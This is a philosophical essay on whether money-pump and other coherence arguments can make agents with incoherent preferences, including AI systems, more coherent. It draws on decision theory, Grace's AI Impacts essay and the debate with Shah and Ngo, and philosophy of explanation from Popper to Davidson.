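# Whether Coherence Arguments Can Change Incoherent Agents

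## What coherence arguments say, and what kind of thing they are

Coherence arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices. Each one aims to show that an agent can end up giving away something it values for no gain if its preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Preferences that satisfy these axioms are called coherent. Philosophers and economists have used such arguments since at least the 1950s, mostly to work out how a rational person's preferences should fit together. Writers on artificial intelligence later used them to predict what very capable machines would be like.

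An argument cannot by itself change an agent, though, so a prediction that incoherent agents will become coherent needs to identify something that would change them. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2021) asked how coherence arguments would affect an AI system, or anyone else, given that they are "not going to fly in from the platonic realm and reshape irrational creatures". (The platonic realm is where philosophers in Plato's tradition place abstract things such as numbers and proofs, which on most accounts cause nothing.) She answered that the arguments correspond to incentives in the world, and that agents, their makers and their competitors may respond to those incentives. How much this explains depends on what a coherence argument is, and people often use the term for several different things.

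### Preferences and expected utility

A preference is a comparison between options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take it to be a judgement. On this view, someone who prefers an apple to a pear regards the apple as more desirable, and this helps explain which one they pick. Many economists instead use the notion of revealed preference, on which preferring the apple just means being disposed to choose it.

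Under the thin notion, it is very hard to show that anything is incoherent, because any behaviour fits some set of wants. Rohin Shah, the AI researcher Grace was answering, had argued this point. Grace illustrates it with a creature that twitches on the ground. If the exact series of twitches that occurs is given a value of 1 and everything else a value of 0, the creature counts as a perfect maximiser.

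Grace replies that coherence concerns behaviour together with the preferences and beliefs that produce it. She imagines a program, Assistant-Bot, that agrees to a gym membership for its user at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and cannot go to the morning classes. An observer could explain all three steps by supposing that the program likes agreeing to things. But if it really wants the user to have a gym, a better gym and more money, and weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, it is still wasting money by its own standards. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in a comment on Grace's essay that nobody has yet said what such inner preferences are in a real system, and that Grace relies on behaviour when she tries to. The objection is fair, and it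 is probably stronger for machines than for people, who can at least report what they want.

Expected utility is a way of scoring uncertain prospects. Take each possible outcome of a lottery *L*, multiply its utility by its probability, and add up the results:

EU(*L*) = *p*₁·*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂·*u*(*o*₂) + …

The utilities come from the agent's own preferences over lotteries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The choice of scale is arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and represent the same preferences.

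John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 which preferences allow this kind of scoring. They have to satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who can neither rank nor equate "two more people learn to read" and "two more people live to sixty" breaks this axiom, and has what philosophers call a preferential gap if a small improvement to either option would not settle the matter.
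- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. The holidaymaker who ranks Cardiff over Bangkok and Bangkok over Amsterdam must rank Cardiff over Amsterdam.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. People who cross a road to pick up a $10 bill accept a minute chance of death for a small gain.
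- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same chance of some third thing leaves their order alone. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee should like a coin-flip for tea or nothing at least as much as a coin-flip for coffee or nothing.

Many people break these rules, and not always through carelessness. The best-known case is the Allais paradox, named after the French economist Maurice Allais. In the encyclopedia's version, there are a hundred numbered tickets. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. They then choose between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, with nothing on the rest. Many take the sure money in the first choice and the $2,500 tickets in the second. In each choice, 66 of the tickets pay the same whichever option a person picks, and without those tickets the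 two choices are identical. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first answer requires 0.34·*u*($2,400) to be larger than 0.33·*u*($2,500) and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function fits both.

### A money pump with three fruits

The simplest coherence argument concerns intransitive preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page written mainly by Grace, describes an agent that prefers apple to pear, pear to quince, and quince to apple, and prefers any fruit to none. Suppose the agent starts with an apple and ten cents, and will pay one cent for each swap to a fruit it prefers.

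| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Cents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – (holds apple) | 10 |
| 1 | apple | quince | 9 |
| 2 | quince | pear | 8 |
| 3 | pear | apple | 7 |
| 4 | apple | quince | 6 |
| 5 | quince | pear | 5 |
| 6 | pear | apple | 4 |

After two rounds, the agent holds the apple it began with and has lost six cents, though it wanted each of the six swaps. It could have spent those cents on fruit, which it also wants, so it is worse off by its own standards. The trading can continue for four more swaps, until the agent has no money left and holds a quince.

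The argument has the same structure whatever the price. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the agent swaps slices of pizza and pays a penny for only one swap in each round. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a university dean charges a new professor $20 for each of three contract swaps. The professor prefers each new contract to the one in hand, but ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

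### Theorem, argument, incentive and belief

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a representation theorem. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a paper that proposes using such theorems to train AI models, gives their general form: behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a utility function, rationalises it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem involves no trades, sequence of events or losses. Applied to the fruit, it shows only that no utility function fits the agent's preferences, since *u*(apple) would have to exceed *u*(pear), *u*(pear) would have to exceed *u*(quince), and *u*(quince) would have to exceed *u*(apple).

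Getting from there to a loss requires an argument with its own premises. One premise is that the agent in the table is short-sighted, judging each swap as though no other would follow. If it knows that exactly three offers are coming, it can reason backwards. It would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means ending with an apple, three cents down. Refusing the second leaves it with a quince, only one cent down, which it prefers. It therefore accepts the first swap and refuses the second, and the pump fails because the agent has willingly paid one cent for a fruit it wanted.

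Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump, and rearranges the offers. In his version, the agent starts with the apple and knows the whole schedule in advance. It can first pay a small sum, say a cent, to keep the apple and end the offers. If it refuses, it can exchange the apple for a pear. If it refuses that too, it can exchange the apple for a quince. The agent again reasons backwards. It would accept the quince if it reached the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between the pear and the quince, and it would take the pear. The first offer is therefore a choice between the apple less a cent and the pear. The agent prefers the apple even at that price, so it pays the cent, although it could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers.

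This argument is much better than the one in the table, and it is clearer how much it assumes. The agent must be willing to pay some small sum for whatever it prefers. Its choice may depend only on the options still open. It must choose rationally, and trust itself to keep doing so, at every point it could reach without making a mistake. The schedule of offers must be possible, and it must be irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. Even with these assumptions, cyclic preferences are the easiest to argue against. Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump for continuity, and the simplest pump against preferential gaps leaves the agent free to refuse the trades, which is one reason some philosophers doubt that completeness can be defended this way.

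An incentive for coherence is different again, because it depends on the agent's surroundings. Alone on an island, the fruit-lover loses no money through its circular tastes. In a market where a dealer comes twice a day and offers a full round of swaps each time, the same tastes cost it six cents a day until its money runs out. It would save those six cents by ranking the fruits consistently, whether or not anyone in the market has heard of decision theory.

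Nor does an incentive guarantee a change. AI Impacts lists what has to hold before an agent left to itself will reform:

- it can detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across many preferences that it has no easy way to inspect;
- the realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority;
- the prospect of loss moves it towards coherence, and not towards the conclusion that losing money must be fine, since each swap was fine;
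- it is able to alter its own preferences.

Any of these can fail. The page concludes that agents generally face some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

Belief in the argument is a mental state with ordinary causes and effects. An agent can have either the belief or the incentive without the other. The islander might read a proof and make its ranking of fruit consistent, even though the inconsistency would never have lost it a cent. The agent in the market might lose six cents a day and never learn why. Someone can also be persuaded by a bad version of the argument, or accept a good one and keep choosing exactly as before.

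### "Ought to be" and "will be"

Much of the trouble in this area comes from confusing the claim that rationality requires coherent preferences with the claim that capable agents will have them. Money-pump arguments in philosophy are about the first claim, and Gustafsson is unusually clear about the limits of his. His argument against cyclic preferences is not meant to show that acyclic ones are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects. He thinks it irrelevant that most people will never meet an exploiter, because whether someone is rational should not depend on the luck of their circumstances. On his view, if preferences force a mistake in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

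A forecast depends heavily on how likely agents are to meet the dealer. If almost none do, almost none lose anything, and a harmless flaw can last indefinitely. So the forecast also needs a premise about how agents come to be as they are. In Grace's reconstruction of the traditional case for expecting coherent AI, the premise is that advanced systems will tend to avoid options that are predictably worse by their own standards, because of the processes that built them, their own efforts and the selection acting on them. She adds that they will become more coherent only until the drawbacks of further coherence outweigh its benefits, and that the situations in which incoherence leads to worse choices may never arise.

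In his reply to Grace, Shah points out that the argument also assumes the system already cares about something. He thinks the argument works if the system cares about reasonably simple things, but he denies that one can infer from intelligence and principles of rationality alone that a system must care about something. Grace largely agreed, and recast her claim as one about the step from weakly having goals to pursuing them consistently. On that reading, coherence arguments apply only to agents that already want something, however confusedly, and how much the arguments change those agents remains an open question.

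### The routes from argument to agent

Grace lists three main routes to greater coherence. An agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences. The processes that produce the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, may favor making it more coherent. Coherent agents may also have some advantage in competition with incoherent ones. She says that none of the parties need to be thinking about coherence arguments. For example, coherence could increase because a trader is tired of losing money, a company wants its product to stop wasting customers' money, or a market bankrupts careless traders.

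Her first route covers two different processes. An agent may understand a coherence argument, accept it and revise its preferences for that reason. Or it may lose money, dislike losing it and change its habits without knowing any theory. Separating these gives four routes in all: the agent accepts the argument; the agent responds to its losses; rivals or selection remove incoherent agents; makers or training correct them. *Revealed Rationality* includes an example of the last route, a proposal in which designers who know the theorem penalise a model for violating the axioms during training, whether or not the model knows the theorem itself.

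The routes also require different evidence. An agent with circular preferences loses money in a market only if someone is in a position to take it. Acceptance needs no exploiter, but it does need a mind that can follow the reasoning and act on it, and in that case the content of an abstract argument seems to help cause the change.

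## How an abstract truth can explain a physical change

It is puzzling how the content of an argument could help cause anything, since content has no mass or location. The physicist Arthur Holly Compton raised this problem long before anyone applied coherence arguments to machines, using an example that *Freedom And Plastic Control* (1972) quotes. Compton had agreed to give a lecture in New Haven, but his work first took him to the Rocky Mountains and then to Italy. He described himself as a phototropic organism, one that turns towards the light, which would not easily leave Italy for a chilly town in Connecticut. He said that his arrival, considered purely as a physical event, was fantastically improbable, yet his audience expected him. The obvious explanation is that he had promised to come, but it is unclear how a promise, which is not a physical object, could move a person across an ocean.

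The philosopher of science Karl Popper took up Compton's problem in a 1965 lecture, "Of Clouds and Clocks". In a passage reprinted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (*Quotation of the Day*, 2012), he extended it to plans, theories, intentions and values, asking how any of these could play a part in physical changes. He thought physics alone, whether deterministic or based on chance, plainly could not explain everything people do with pens and bulldozers. He proposed "plastic control", in which a theory or an agreement guides people without fixing their movements, and they can criticise and change it in turn.

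### Popper's three worlds

In his lecture *Three Worlds*, Popper (1978) divided reality into three parts. World 1 contains physical bodies and forces, world 2 contains experiences and thoughts, and world 3 contains the products of the human mind, such as theories, symphonies, constitutions and numbers. A printed copy of *Hamlet* belongs to world 1, but the play, which is the same in every edition, belongs to world 3. In these terms, a money-pump argument is a world 3 object, and a reader's grasp of it is an event in world 2.

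Popper argues for world 3 by using his opponents' own test for what is real. Physicalists, who hold that only physical things exist, count magnetic fields and X-rays as real because these act on bodies. Popper applies the same test to theories. People have used science to change the physical world enormously, so theories also act on bodies, and far more than screwdrivers or scissors do. But they always act indirectly. Special relativity could contribute to the atomic bomb only because physicists became interested in it, worked out its consequences and understood them. Similarly, an airport plan is useless to someone who cannot read plans.

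Popper also gives the obvious reply, which is that the bomb was built with help from the thinking of Einstein, the French physicist Paul Langevin and others, and from the papers they wrote and read, rather than from relativity itself. A physicalist would go further and replace the thinking with brain processes. On this view, ink, light and neural activity change the reader of a coherence argument, without any contribution from the argument itself.

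Popper answers that the content of a theory goes beyond anything people have thought or written. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and only later that year found that *E* = *mc*² followed from it. The theory had that consequence before he noticed it, so Popper concludes that the theory cannot be a mere aspect of Einstein's thoughts. He considers the natural numbers an even better example. Nobody can write out the whole infinite sequence, but people still make discoveries about it, such as Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Popper compares the sequence to someone sitting for a portrait, who does very little but still has a causal influence on the painter.

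Popper's comparison between a number sequence and a painter's sitter is not convincing, because a sitter influences the painter by reflecting light into the painter's eyes, and a number sequence reflects no light. In the same lecture, Popper says that causal relations, such as Faraday's influence on Maxwell, hold between thought processes and not between thought contents, which is close to what his opponents believe. But he has a point about explanation. Suppose physicists in several countries, with different brains and different notes, all derive the same formula. A complete record of their brain processes would make their agreement look like a coincidence unless it also included what the theory implies. One can accept this without believing that the theory itself causes anything.

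### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, philosophers at the Australian National University, developed a more careful version of this idea in papers from 1988 onwards. They distinguish a property that produces an effect from a property that ensures that something will produce the effect.

One example is a square peg that will not go through a round hole as wide as the peg's side. On any particular push, a small piece of wood near a corner stops the peg by pressing against the rim. If someone turns the peg a few degrees, a different piece of wood meets a different part of the rim. The peg's squareness ensures that some piece of wood will be in the way, though the squareness itself does not press on anything.

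Jackson and Pettit give three conditions. If a higher-level property meets all of them, it does no causal work of its own in producing an effect:

- It can help to produce the effect only if some other, lower-level property does.
- It does not produce the lower-level property's presence, as one falling domino knocks over the next.
- It does not combine with the lower-level property to produce the effect, as two people combine to push a car.

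Their other example is a fragile glass that breaks when someone knocks it. Its fragility can contribute to the breaking only if its molecular structure does. The fragility did not create that structure, and it does not add a second force to the knock. By the three conditions, then, the fragility does not produce the breaking. Yet "it broke because it was fragile" is a good explanation, because we learn from it that the glass had some structure that would give way under such a knock.

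Jackson and Pettit say that a property like this "programs for" the effect, much as a computer program ensures that the machine's electrical states change in the right way without being an extra electrical force. A higher-level property is causally relevant, in their sense, when its presence ensures, or at least makes probable, that some lower-level property is there to produce the effect. Explanations that cite such a property are program explanations. A process explanation names the particular lower-level cause, such as the piece of wood.

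Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, objected that this leaves the higher-level property with no causal role. If the wood does all the blocking, then mentioning squareness only gives us information about the real cause. He argued more generally that if a physical cause is sufficient for an effect, nothing else causes that effect unless it has two complete causes, and it would be strange if that were so in every case.

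Pettit argues, in both the original papers and later work, that the two properties do not compete because ensuring an effect and producing it are different roles. In *The Program Model, Difference-Makers, and the Exclusion Problem* (2017), he compares his model with theories on which a cause is whatever makes a difference to the effect. Squareness passes this test. If the peg had been round and narrow enough, it would have gone through, whereas if that one piece of wood had been elsewhere, another would probably have blocked it. A barometer reading, unlike squareness, only carries information, and it fails the test because holding the needle still does not stop the storm.

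Kim is right that program explanation does not give higher-level properties any additional causal power. This should disappoint anyone who hoped to show that minds act on bodies over and above what brains do. But someone who wants to know why an agent keeps losing money can accept Kim's point and still learn something from the explanation.

### The fruit trader in three layers

One example is the trader who prefers apple to pear, pear to quince and quince to apple, and pays a cent for every swap. At the lowest layer there are only physical events: the dealer holds out a quince, the trader sees it, an arm moves and a coin changes hands. A full list of these events would account separately for each cent the trader loses.

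The next level of explanation is the circular preference, which means the trader will pay to swap whichever fruit it holds for another. So a losing swap is always available, provided the dealer has all three fruits and the trader looks only one swap ahead. The trader would still have lost money if the dealer had come in the afternoon instead of the morning, or if the trader had started with a pear. The list of physical events does not show this, because it covers only the swaps that took place.

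Mathematics explains why the trader keeps swapping until its money runs out. If its preferences contained no circle, each swap would bring a fruit it preferred to the last, and it could never return to a fruit it had given up, since that would complete a circle. With *n* kinds of fruit, it could therefore make at most *n* − 1 swaps. With three kinds, it could make two swaps and lose at most two cents. If its preferences form a circle, it always wants another swap and stops only when it has spent all ten cents.

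That reasoning uses no facts about coins, dealers or brains. The theorem connects the circular preference to the endless supply of swaps, and makes that connection necessary. Unlike the circular preference, the theorem is not a property of the trader, so it does not fit Jackson and Pettit's model in quite the same way. It is equally true on an island without dealers and of a trader who ranks the fruits consistently, so it cannot be what makes one trader lose ten cents and another lose two.

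### Whether the mathematics is a cause

Some philosophers believe that mathematics can explain physical facts non-causally. *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange, 2013) gives the example of a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She always fails, because 23 is not divisible by three.

A more famous example concerns the bridges of Königsberg. Nobody ever managed to walk around the town crossing every bridge exactly once. Whenever walkers come to a piece of land by one bridge, they have to leave it by another, unless they are starting or finishing there. So for such a walk to be possible, at most two pieces of land can have an odd number of bridges. When the mathematician Leonhard Euler considered the problem in 1735, all four pieces of land in the town had an odd number, one with five bridges and the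 others with three each. Lange contrasts this with an ordinary causal explanation, for example that nobody succeeded because someone was waiting to shoot anyone who tried. Euler's reasoning shows that the walk was impossible, and would have been even under different laws of physics.

Lange argues that such explanations work by showing that a fact was more inevitable than causal laws could make it. They may mention causes and contingent facts, such as the number of children. He considers them non-causal because their explanatory power does not come from describing how causes produced the result.

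Whether the fruit trader's case belongs here depends on what we want to explain. Nobody has ever found utilities for the three fruits that match the trader's preferences because the utility of an apple would have to be larger than itself. This explanation is just like the one for the strawberries. But the theorem does not make it inevitable that the trader would lose ten cents on Tuesday, since the dealer could have stayed at home or the trader could have got bored. Lange similarly says that in biology we must narrow down what is to be explained before we accept that certain explanations by natural selection are distinctively mathematical. Mathematics explains why the swaps had no natural stopping point, given that the trader accepted each swap it preferred, while causal facts explain why the trader was there and accepted them.

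If someone throws sticks spinning into the air, more of them will be nearly horizontal at any moment than nearly vertical. The philosopher Peter Lipton explained this by saying that there are more ways for a stick to be horizontal. Lange suspects that the explanation also depends on physical tendencies, such as the thrower being equally likely to release a stick at any angle. If all the sticks were spinning about horizontal axes, they would be vertical as often as horizontal. Likewise, a forecast that incoherent agents will tend to lose money depends on how often dealers come and how much they notice, which we can't learn from a theorem.

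Some critics of Lange's view think his examples are really causal explanations, because they depend so much on contingent facts. Carl Craver and Mark Povich objected that the reasoning also works in reverse. If a mother did share twenty-three strawberries equally among her children, then she does not have three children, but her success with the strawberries does not explain how many she has. The same is true of the trader. If it deals every day with a tireless dealer who offers every possible swap, and never loses more than two cents, then its preferences contain no circle. Its trading record would be good evidence about its preferences but would not explain them.

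Lange replied that the explanation gets its direction from facts that form part of the task or arrangement people have in mind when they ask the question. In *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations*, Povich argues that this reply is too obscure to rule out the reversed cases, unless Lange adds what looks like an ad hoc stipulation or accepts a strong realism about essences. The direction has a simpler source in the fruit trader's case, because the preference exists before the swaps and helps cause them. This suggests that, at least here, the mathematical explanation relies on a causal one.

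According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*, nearly everyone can accept that mathematics is an excellent way to represent causes, such as when it helps explain why Halley's comet has a 75-year orbit. Philosophers disagree about whether mathematics ever explains physical facts in some other way. The fruit trader example doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because neither side believes that the theorem acts on the trader.

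### Reasons that nobody has in mind

Popper thought that a theory could change the physical world only after someone understood it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described cases in which a reason explains behaviour even though nobody has understood it, and he called such reasons free-floating rationales. For example, a cuckoo chick that hatches in another bird's nest pushes the other eggs out. The reason is that it will then get all the food its foster parents bring, but the chick doesn't know this. Nobody designed the behaviour for that purpose either, because it evolved by natural selection. On Dennett's view, a biologist who works out the reason has discovered something that was already there.

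A free-floating rationale can also involve coherence. Imagine a fruit-seller with the trader's circular tastes who follows an old shop rule against taking back a fruit she has given up that day. She starts with an apple, swaps it for a quince and the quince for a pear, and then has to refuse the apple. She has paid two cents and holds a fruit she likes less than the one she began with, but she still has eight cents. Suppose nobody in the shop knows why the rule exists, and it has survived because shops without it went out of business. The money-pump argument then gives the reason for the rule, even though nobody there has ever thought of the argument.

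Grace means this sort of thing when she says that agents, makers and competitors can respond to incentives for coherence without thinking about the arguments. Popper's account fits someone who is convinced by reading a money-pump argument, while Dennett's fits a market that ruins careless traders or a shop that keeps whatever rule happens to work.

A clever observer can invent a rationale for almost anything. If the shop's rule came from a superstition about returned fruit, and no shop ever did better because of it, then the money-pump argument describes a benefit of the rule but does not explain why the shop has it. For a free-floating rationale to explain something, the benefit must have affected what survived or what people kept doing, and that historical claim may be false.

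### What an experiment can vary

An experimenter can't compare a world where a theorem is true with one where it is false, but can test the theorem's role by varying an agent's preferences, which changes the theorem's predictions. If a dealer offers every possible swap among three fruits, short-sighted agents should lose all their money if their preferences are circular and two cents at most if they aren't.

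The experimenter can also vary whether there is a dealer and whether the agents know the argument. For agents that start with circular preferences, the comparisons would look like this:

| | Agent does not know the argument | Agent knows the argument |
|---|---|---|
| **No dealer** | No losses and no argument, so any change has some other source | A greater change than in the cell to the left suggests that learning the argument matters |
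| **Dealer present** | A greater change than in the cell above suggests that losses matter | A change may come from the losses, the argument or both |

Even a clear result in the top right-hand cell would not show why people revised their preferences. They might have seen that the argument is sound, or an expert might have impressed them. To separate these explanations, the experimenter could give some people a sound argument and others an equally fluent one with a hidden mistake. If both groups revised their preferences to the same extent, the soundness of the argument would have made no difference. If the people given the flawed argument noticed the mistake and kept their preferences, soundness would help explain the changes in the other group, through people's ability to recognise it. This is probably as close as an experiment can come to varying the theorem.

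### What has to be inside the agent

All of this assumes that the trader has a circular preference and that an experimenter can find or create it. That is harder than it sounds because, as Shah points out, any behaviour fits some utility function. As Grace reconstructs his argument, if we know only that a creature maximises expected utility, we know nothing about what it will do, so we cannot conclude that it will be goal-directed in the ordinary sense of behaving similarly across situations and gathering resources.

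Grace illustrates this with someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted to be in Paris for a while, even though the airline could claim to have pumped them for money. Similarly, perhaps the fruit trader enjoys going round the circle, and six cents is a fair price for two rounds. Nobody could rule this out from the record of its swaps.

Grace first replies that although Shah's argument shows coherence never rules out any behaviour completely, a forecast only needs some behaviours to become more likely than others. This is correct, but it establishes little without Grace's second reply, which explains where the change in probability would come from.

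Her second reply is about inner preferences. If the twitching creature, which she calls Alex, in fact has conflicting preferences and can notice and correct the conflict, it will do so, and its behaviour will change. A utility function that an observer invents to fit the twitches has no effect on this, and would not have helped anyone predict the next twitch either.

Grace then asks the reader to imagine two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. The cars look the same from the street, but the first couple will probably stay, while the second will, Grace hopes, settle their argument and drive off. The difference inside the cars is therefore real, and it helps predict whether each car will move later.

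The example works well because a car's "mind" is made up of people, and we know what it is for a person to want to swim. It is less clear what the passengers correspond to in a single agent. Grace points out that people often find their own preferences in conflict and try to resolve them, which is some evidence that a person has inner preferences as well as behaviour. She offers nothing similar for machines. In a footnote, she says she is not entirely sure what should count as a preference, and suggests that it depends on something like whether a feature of the agent tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in a range of circumstances.

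That footnote prompted Ngo's objection. He compared expected utility to the "health points" of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, for instance that it is always better to have more. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it does not follow that they have health points. Ngo thinks that expected utility is clearly related to something important in real agents, but that nobody yet understands the relation well. When Grace claimed that anything with weak goals has reason to become an expected utility maximiser, he said that he did not know what the claim meant and doubted that anyone else did.

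Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that health points could still be very valuable. He thought it would be a great advance if someone proved that doctors deciding which patients to treat first should reason as though patients had health points, even without a definition of "damage". Ngo agreed that the concept would be useful if it helped doctors set priorities. But he thought it would be a disaster as a guide to designing an artificial liver, because health points have no clear meaning at the level of cells and tissues.

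We can similarly separate explaining the fruit trader's loss from predicting that it will reform. To explain where its ten cents went, we need only its disposition to pay for each swap, and dispositions can explain things. As Lange notes, many philosophers, including Jackson and Pettit, believe that a substance's solubility causally explains why it dissolved in water, even if the solubility did not itself bring this about. Ngo's objection does little damage to this kind of explanation, but much more to the prediction that the trader will reform. To reform, the trader needs something in it that registers the missing cents as a loss and can change whatever is causing the loss, and we can't infer either ability from a disposition to swap fruit.

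A record of trades cannot always show whether an agent is incoherent. In another of Grace's examples, a creature values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on every other day. Grace says that if it really does value Tuesday's red balls more, it is not incoherent and faces no obvious pressure to change. But a creature that always wants red balls for the same reason, and weighs that reason inconsistently, could make exactly the same trades, and it would have something to correct.

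We can sometimes tell such creatures apart. We could offer the fruit trader a free device that locks its purse after the second swap. If it likes going round the circle, it should refuse the device, and if it dislikes losing money and can see what is happening, it should accept. Shah's point still applies, because some utility function will fit either answer. But the rival explanations have to become more contrived as we test more situations. Such tests give us better grounds for attributing a preference, but we still wouldn't know what a preference is in terms of circuits or neurons, which is what Ngo wanted.

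Shah and Grace disagreed less than it first appeared. Shah doubted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything, and he could imagine even superintelligent systems that could not accurately be described as caring about anything. Grace's distinction between weakly and strongly having goals allows for such systems. A system weakly has goals if it has some sort of drive towards something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, so that its decisions maximise expected utility. Shah accepted that coherence arguments help explain how a system might go from weakly having goals to strongly having them.

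They also agreed that they did not know how strong the effect is. Grace pictured a scale of goal-directedness, with a force pulling things towards the upper end. She thought the force probably does not exist at the very bottom. It might become substantial as soon as a system has any goals at all, or it might stay weak until the system is close to maximally goal-directed. If Ngo is right, nobody can yet say exactly what such a scale would measure.

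## How accepting the argument could change someone's preferences

Suppose the fruit trader is a person. She reads about the money pump, and a week later she ranks the three fruits consistently. If the argument caused this change, she must have understood what she read, seen that it described her own preferences, concluded that she had to give up at least one of them, and then lost one.

She could have got stuck at any of these points. The simple money pump is easy to follow, but Gustafsson's improved version needs backward reasoning that many readers will lose track of. Someone who only half understands it may just become wary of people offering such trades.

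She may find it harder to recognise herself in the argument. If she chooses between apples and pears on Monday, pears and quinces on Tuesday, and quinces and apples on Wednesday, each choice looks sensible on the day, and she will notice that her preferences form a cycle only if she considers all three choices together. She may also deny that the description fits her, and insist that she enjoys going round the cycle.

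Even if she admits to the circle, she could simply avoid dealers. Or she could argue in the other direction: she is certain of all three preferences, so one of the argument's premises must be false, perhaps the premise that it is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free. If an argument is valid, she cannot consistently accept its premises and reject its conclusion, but she still has to decide which of them to give up. (Grace has a similar doubt about which way agents will reform after losing money.)

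Whether accepting the conclusion is enough to change her preference depends on what a preference is. If it is a judgement about which fruit is better, changing her mind about the fruit changes her preference. If it is a disposition to choose, she may decide that quinces are no better than apples and keep choosing quinces, just as many people keep smoking after deciding that cigarettes aren't worth it.

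### Carroll's regress

A friend might hope to get a stubborn reader past these obstacles by giving her another premise. Lewis Carroll, who wrote the *Alice* books and taught mathematics at Oxford, showed why this cannot always work in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue that the journal *Mind* published in 1895. The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down three statements based on Euclid:

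- (A) Two things equal to a third thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are both equal to a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles asks him to accept that as a further statement, C. The Tortoise does, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles replies that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise has him write that down as D, accepts it, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles says that "Logic would take you by the throat, and force you to do it", and the Tortoise has him enter this in the notebook as E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

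Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that Carroll's dialogue drew no response in his lifetime, although logicians had responded immediately to a puzzle he published the year before. Philosophers have since responded to the dialogue many times. Fandom's wiki page *What the tortoise said to achilles* mentions a 1999 survey by Takahiro Isashiki, who concluded that all previous attempts to solve the dialogue's puzzle had failed and offered his own solution.

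The fruit trader could behave like the Tortoise. She accepts that anyone with circular preferences should give one of them up, and that her own preferences are circular, but does not conclude that she should give one up. When her friend points out that this follows, she agrees but still does not draw the conclusion. Adding more premises would only give her more things to believe, when she needs some tendency to move from believing the premises to believing the conclusion. According to Fandom, the philosopher Peter Winch took the dialogue to show that learning to infer involves learning to do something, as well as learning how statements are related.

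If an agent lacks this tendency altogether, no argument can give it to them, because they would already need it to follow the argument. It has to come from somewhere else, such as evolution, upbringing, practice or a designer. For example, a program might store the sentence "circular preferences waste money" and print it on request, while the part that trades fruit never uses it. Storing more sentences about rationality would not help.

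The trader also needs a tendency to drop the preferences she concludes she ought to drop. Without it, she could correctly infer that she ought to drop a preference and still keep it, which is the same problem the smoker has. Adding the premise "I ought to do what I conclude I ought to do" would not help her, just as adding C did not help the Tortoise.

But Carroll's Tortoise is a very unusual reasoner. He can infer when he wants to, since he anticipates Achilles' moves and sees what each concession will commit him to. Real people reason well about some things, such as other people's money, and badly about others, such as their own tastes. So the regress is a good objection to the idea that an argument could reform an agent by itself, but it gives us little reason to expect that arguments seldom change people.

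### Reasons as causes

If the trader accepts the argument and revises her preferences, we would ordinarily say that she revised them because she accepted it. Philosophers once disagreed about whether this "because" describes a cause. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, many of the American philosopher Donald Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything when he published "Actions, Reasons and Causes" in 1963. They thought that saying Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude makes sense of the kneeling without citing its cause. Davidson did the most to overturn this consensus.

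Davidson's main argument starts from the fact that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. A man who wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will help may exercise only because he enjoys it. To get from "he exercised *and* he wanted to lose weight" to "he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight", we have to add something, and Davidson saw no good candidate except causation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents his case for the causal view as the argument that people have many reasons for acting as they did, and only a causal account can pick out the one they acted on.

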